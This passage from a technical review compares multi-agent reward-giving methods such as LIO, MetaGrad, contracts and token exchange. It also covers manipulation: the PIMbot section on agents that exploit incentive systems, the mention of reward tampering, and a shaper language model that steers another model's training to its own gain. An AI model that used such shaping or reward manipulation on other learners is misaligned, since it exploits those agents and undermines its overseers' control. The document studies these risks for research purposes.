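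*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the worst results for LIO. In the paper's own method, LASE, each agent gives away a share of its reward, with larger shares for agents whose actions have helped it. The paper reports that, over five runs per game, LIO struggled in the coin game, Cleanup, a hunting game and a game about clearing snowdrifts. Its version of Cleanup differs considerably from the 2020 version. It has four agents, each sees only part of the map, and there is no cleaning beam, so an agent must stand on the waste to remove it.

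They also tried larger versions of two of the games, with eight agents on a 12×12 map. The total rewards were:

| Method | Cleanup | Snowdrift |
|---|---|---|
| LASE | 56.5 | 232.6 |
| Inequity aversion | 20.8 | 227.8 |
| Social Influence | 3.5 | 207.5 |
| LIO | 1.3 | 20.3 |
| Ordinary actor-critic | 0.1 | 135.0 |

LIO's score of 20.3 in Snowdrift is strangely low. Clearing a drift reduces an agent's reward by 4 but gives every agent 6, including the one that cleared it, so even a selfish agent gains 2. With eight agents, each cleared drift adds 8 × 6 − 4 = 44 to the total, so LIO's score means the agents cleared less than half a drift per episode on average, out of 12 available. Yet a LIO agent that gave no incentives would be an ordinary learner, and ordinary learners scored 135.

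Either LIO's incentives or its training settings seem to have stopped agents from doing what was already in their interest. The incentives may have outweighed the game's own rewards. If each giver could award up to 2, as in the original Cleanup, one of eight agents could receive up to 14 at every step, perhaps for doing nothing useful. Kong and colleagues note that the scale of LIO's incentives has to be set by hand for each game. They list the training settings for LASE but not for LIO, so it is hard to tell whether the settings were poor or the method has a basic weakness. In Li and colleagues' ten-agent test, LIO scored about half as much as RESVO, which suggests that settings are at least part of the explanation.

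Altmann and colleagues directly tested how the size of rewards affects LIO and other methods, with 20 runs per method. Their own method, DRIVE, has agents compare rewards and shifts reward from those that exploit others to those they exploit. At the original payoffs, LIO cooperated well in the Prisoner's Dilemma but less than DRIVE and two other methods in the two-player coin game. They then changed the size of all rewards during training, without changing which choices were selfish and which were cooperative. LIO still cooperated in a four-player coin game, but its cooperation deteriorated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two-player coin game and a 12-agent apple-harvesting game.

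In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cap on incentives explains much of this. Altmann and colleagues capped LIO's incentives at 3, as in the 2020 experiments, and did not adjust the cap when the rewards changed. One of their schedules multiplied all rewards by at least 10, so an agent that cooperated gave up at least 10 instead of 1, which was more than any incentive LIO could give. Another schedule raised rewards steadily, and the amount given up passed 3 halfway through training. The cap cannot explain any failure under a third schedule, in which rewards shrank towards zero. There, the incentives may have become too large relative to the game's own rewards.

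These tests show that LIO needs retuning when the size of the rewards changes, which is a problem if nobody can predict the change. They don't show that LIO would fail at the new payoffs if the cap were set suitably. Tying the cap to the rewards agents have recently observed might remove much of the problem, at least when rewards grow.

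## Can reward-giving be abused, and where does LIO stand in cooperative AI research?

LIO's agents are selfish, and the paper closes by warning that nothing in the method stops one of them from using incentives to exploit the others. It leaves open how to prevent this and suggests drawing on research into reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces rewards instead of doing the task. With LIO, an agent can directly alter another agent's reward, and the recipient's learning algorithm accepts any reward it is given.

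### Deliberate misuse

Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PIMbot*, tested what happens when one member of a LIO group misbehaves. They used a robot simulator to run the Prisoner's Dilemma and Escape Rooms with two and four agents, running each environment ten times.

In one Escape Room test, the manipulator sent the other agents a constant reward whatever they did, far larger than any reward in the game. The group sometimes escaped during the first 1,800 episodes, while the agents were still exploring, but then cooperation collapsed. Nikkhoo and colleagues explain that the constant reward swamps all others, so recipients see no difference between their actions and stop learning. A simpler explanation may be that escaping would end the rewards. In the original Escape Room, an episode ends as soon as one agent gets out, so an agent that receives a large reward at every step does best if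 nobody escapes.

LIO caps incentives, but the cap is part of the giver's network, so it doesn't protect recipients from a giver that removes it. A cap on the recipient's side would be an obvious defence, but the paper doesn't test one. The paper suggests having agents keep exploring independently of the incentives, or having a central unit manage the exchange of rewards, though a central unit would bring back the outside authority that LIO was meant to avoid.

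Another manipulator gave incentives as usual but ignored those it received. It consistently earned more from the game than its partners. In the Escape Room this also helped the group, which reached the best collective return after 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000 in ER(2,1), and after 10,500 instead of 14,000 in ER(4,2). This is probably because an agent that ignores rewards for pulling the lever soon stops pulling it, so the group settles its roles faster. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the manipulator got the highest possible reward, which requires defecting while its partner cooperates.

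### Would a selfish agent keep paying?

Once a recipient has acted, a giver that loses the full amount it gives gains nothing in that round by giving, so recipients may have little reason to expect a reward. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, prove a related result about zero-sum gifting, in which the giver loses whatever the others gain. In their one-shot games, players choose their moves and gifts at the same time. Whatever the others do, a player is better off making the same move without the gift. So no equilibrium in which players act without randomizing includes a gift, and adding the option to give doesn't change the players' moves at those equilibria.

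In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) cite this theorem as showing that gifting cannot change the Nash equilibria of a game, but the theorem doesn't cover repeated games. Wang and colleagues point out that repetition can create new equilibria, in which one agent's behaviour depends on receiving a gift.

Gifts can also affect which of the existing equilibria learners reach. In the Stag Hunt, two players get 2 each if they hunt together and 1 each if they both forage. A player who hunts alone gets −10 in the riskiest version. Learners often end up foraging. Wang and colleagues found that being able to give gifts made learners more likely to end up hunting together, even though neither player gives anything once they are doing so.

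The theorem doesn't apply to LIO, because LIO's incentives depend on what the recipient has just done and carry almost no penalty for the giver during training. The incentive function also stays fixed while the recipient plays an episode and learns from it, so the recipient responds to rewards it has already received rather than to promises. But the giver is committed to that function only until its next update, and incentives in the original Escape Room did eventually fall below the penalty for pulling the lever.

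### Contracts that agents can refuse

Christoffersen and colleagues make the promise binding. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract, a rule for transferring reward between agents based on the state of the game and their actions. Any agent can veto it. If all accept, the transfers happen automatically, but every agent can still choose any action.

Their example uses the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as the LIO paper. Under the contract, an agent that defects pays the other 1.5, and the payments cancel if both defect. One agent's reward becomes:

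| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | −1 | −1.5 |
| **Agent defects** | −1.5 | −2 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.5 whatever the other agent does, and any fine above 1 would also make it the better choice. Both agents have reason to accept the contract, because they each get −1 if they accept and −2 if they refuse.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, with contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible collective return. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent could gain by changing its policy from any point in the game onwards, which rules out empty threats. The theorem has demanding conditions:

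- Every agent observes the full state of the game.
- Only one agent can propose contracts.
- The available contracts cover every combination of state and actions, with transfers as large as the largest return the game allows. A smaller set is enough if the next state always reveals who deviated.

The guarantee fails if two or more agents can propose contracts, because an agent may first steer the game towards a state where it can demand more for accepting another's contract. Jackson and Wilkie had found a similar problem with competing offers.

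The proposer can also take the entire gain, since the others will accept anything that leaves them no worse off than refusing. In the example above, it could demand a transfer of 1 for signing. It would then get 0 and its partner −2, which is what the partner would have got from mutual defection. The authors suggest that designers who care about fairness limit the size of transfers, though this may lower the collective return.

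In experiments with two, four and eight agents, contracts produced higher collective returns than gifting or selfish learning in every game, including Cleanup, except a two-agent harvesting game with enough apples for both. In the larger versions of Cleanup, good contracts were hard to find with standard training. The researchers got better results by first training the agents under random contracts, so that they learned the value of each contract.

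The contract experiments didn't include LIO for comparison. The contracts were also designed by hand, so agents in Cleanup could only choose how much reward to give for each piece of waste removed. LIO has to learn which behaviour to reward, although its designers gave it some help with this in Cleanup.

### Central designers and simpler exchanges

MetaGrad is the central planner from the 2021 follow-up by Yang and colleagues. It differentiates through the agents' policy updates as LIO does, but chooses incentives to raise the group's total reward. Yang and colleagues argue that MetaGrad applies more widely because it only needs agents that learn from their rewards, while LIO needs at least some owners to choose LIO agents. MetaGrad solved Escape Rooms with five and ten agents. A planner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in one run out of eight, and that run used the same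 random seed that was used to tune its settings.

MetaGrad also set taxes in a simulated economy where agents gather materials, trade and build houses. It did better than the US federal tax schedule on a measure combining productivity and equality. In one run the researchers examined closely, it first raised this measure by taxing skilled agents heavily. This evened out incomes at once, but productivity collapsed before MetaGrad changed its tax policy. Like LIO, MetaGrad looked only one policy update ahead, so it could miss damage that took longer to appear.

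Other researchers had much more trouble with it. In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) ran MetaGrad ten times in each of three games with five or seven agents, and it failed to converge in any of them. One game was an Escape Room with three levers, only one of which worked in any given episode. MetaGrad's agents earned a total of 2.5 per step there, while agents under the other methods earned between 23 and 27.

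In Cleanup, MetaGrad began by rewarding all actions, including those that were neither cleaning nor harvesting. At most learning rates, it withdrew the reward for these other actions too slowly, and the agents became inactive. Once they stopped earning anything, the planner had almost nothing to learn from. Higher learning rates made training unstable. The rewards for these other actions resemble the unearned rewards in PIMbot, but they were unintentional.

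Gasztowtt and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed the right settings. MetaGrad did work in their Escape Room when the working lever never changed, given careful tuning and a cost for giving incentives. Their results show that the method is hard to tune, which is a serious drawback when using it in a new environment.

Token exchange avoids learning an incentive function. *MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method, MATE, in which an agent that finds its situation improving sends its neighbours a reward of fixed size, called a token. Each neighbour checks whether it is also doing better, with the token included, and replies with a reward or a penalty. No agent needs to know how the others learn.

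However, the token's size matters. A token of 1 worked well in the standard coin game but failed when the researchers shrank the game's rewards, and cooperation fell when two agents used tokens of different sizes. MEDIATE therefore has each agent derive a token from its own estimate of future reward. The agents then calculate the group's average without revealing their individual values.

In the *MEDIATE* experiments on a six-agent coin game, 50% of the coins that agents collected under the better version of MEDIATE were their own colour, compared with 39% under MATE and 17% under LIO. Agents that ignored colour would score about one in six, so LIO had essentially no effect. In the two-agent game with smaller rewards, LIO matched MATE at 69%, while MEDIATE reached 97%. Altmann and colleagues did not test agents that cheat in the exchange, but say such tests would be helpful.

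Two methods from 2026, DRIVE and the sequence-model agents of Weis and colleagues, also need less information than LIO, because their agents don't need to know how the others learn. If such methods keep working in larger games, there will be less reason to differentiate through another agent's update, which is difficult.

### LIO against a funder's criteria

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this field, lists three criteria for methods like LIO in its call for proposals, *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*. If everyone adopts the method, the group should very probably reach a good collective outcome. Universal adoption should also be an equilibrium, so that nobody gains by switching to something else. Finally, the method should still work when some agents don't use it. The foundation also warns that such methods may be dual-use, meaning they can do harm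 as well as good, and it won't fund work whose risks outweigh its benefits.

LIO meets the first criterion in small games, but the evidence from larger groups is mostly unfavourable.

LIO fails the equilibrium criterion in the Prisoner's Dilemma because an owner has a reason to modify a LIO agent to ignore the incentives it receives. Two cooperating LIO agents get −1 each, but PIMbot's manipulator got 0 by ignoring incentives.

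This temptation exists because giving incentives barely reduces the giver's own reward. If the full amount were deducted, the manipulator would lose its advantage. A partner that keeps exploring needs incentives of more than 1 per round to go on cooperating, so the manipulator would end up below −1, worse off than under mutual cooperation. But in the simple model used for the convergence proof, full deduction also keeps two honest LIO agents from settling into full cooperation.

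Robustness to agents that don't use LIO depends on the game. A single LIO agent can teach an ordinary learner to pull the lever in the Escape Room, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it exploits such a learner. PIMbot also included an agent that simply stayed at the start. The other three still solved ER(4,2), but ER(4,3) became impossible because it needs all four agents, which is not really a flaw in LIO. The collapse caused by unearned rewards is more serious.

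The dual-use concern applies to LIO because the same incentive function can support a fair division of work or one-sided exploitation. *Cooperative Agents*, part of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online curriculum, explains that opponent shaping is appealing because it could make other learning agents cooperate even if nobody controls their design or goals. LIO isn't among the readings. The curriculum also distinguishes agents that keep learning after deployment from those that don't, and LIO can influence only agents that are still learning.

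### Language-model agents

That restriction matters for language models, because a LIO incentive cannot change a model whose weights stay fixed once it is in use. The model might still respond to an offer of payment in its prompt, but through a different process from the one LIO uses.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) studied language models that do keep learning. They trained two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to play simple repeated games. One copy updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, used their method, ShapeLLM. It updated only after five episodes, so its training took into account how its opponent changed in the meantime.

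In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and got 1 each per round, while a shaper got 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. In the Stag Hunt, where both players want to coordinate, a shaper raised both players' rewards from 1.30 to 3.96. These results show that a language model can learn to steer another model's training in ways that harm or help it. But the shaper influenced its opponent only through its moves, not by giving rewards. Weis and colleagues' experiments on in-context learning didn't involve reward-giving either.

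In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested payments between language models without training the models. They told six models, released in 2024 and 2025, to maximize their own points in four social dilemmas. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07. In the contract condition, each model proposed payments that depended on the players' actions, and the models voted on which proposal to use. The average rose to 0.80, compared with 0.70 when a mediator could act on the players' behalf and 0.59 when the game was repeated.

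The gains from contracts were uneven. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that the contracts can support cooperation in equilibrium, but rejecting every contract and defecting remains an equilibrium. The models worked out their payments by reasoning about the game's rules, and none learned an incentive function from its effect on others' learning.

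The closest work to learned reward-giving by a language model comes from Gasztowtt and colleagues, who proposed language models as an alternative to planners like MetaGrad. The model generates a set of incentives or taxes, is given the group's results after training under them, and then generates another set. In the three-lever Escape Room, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash found good incentives after about 30 evaluation steps, compared with more than 4,000 for the other methods that succeeded. That count excludes the many episodes the agents spent training between suggestions. The language model in these tests was a central planner working for the group, so the tests don't show how selfish language models would use the power to reward each other.
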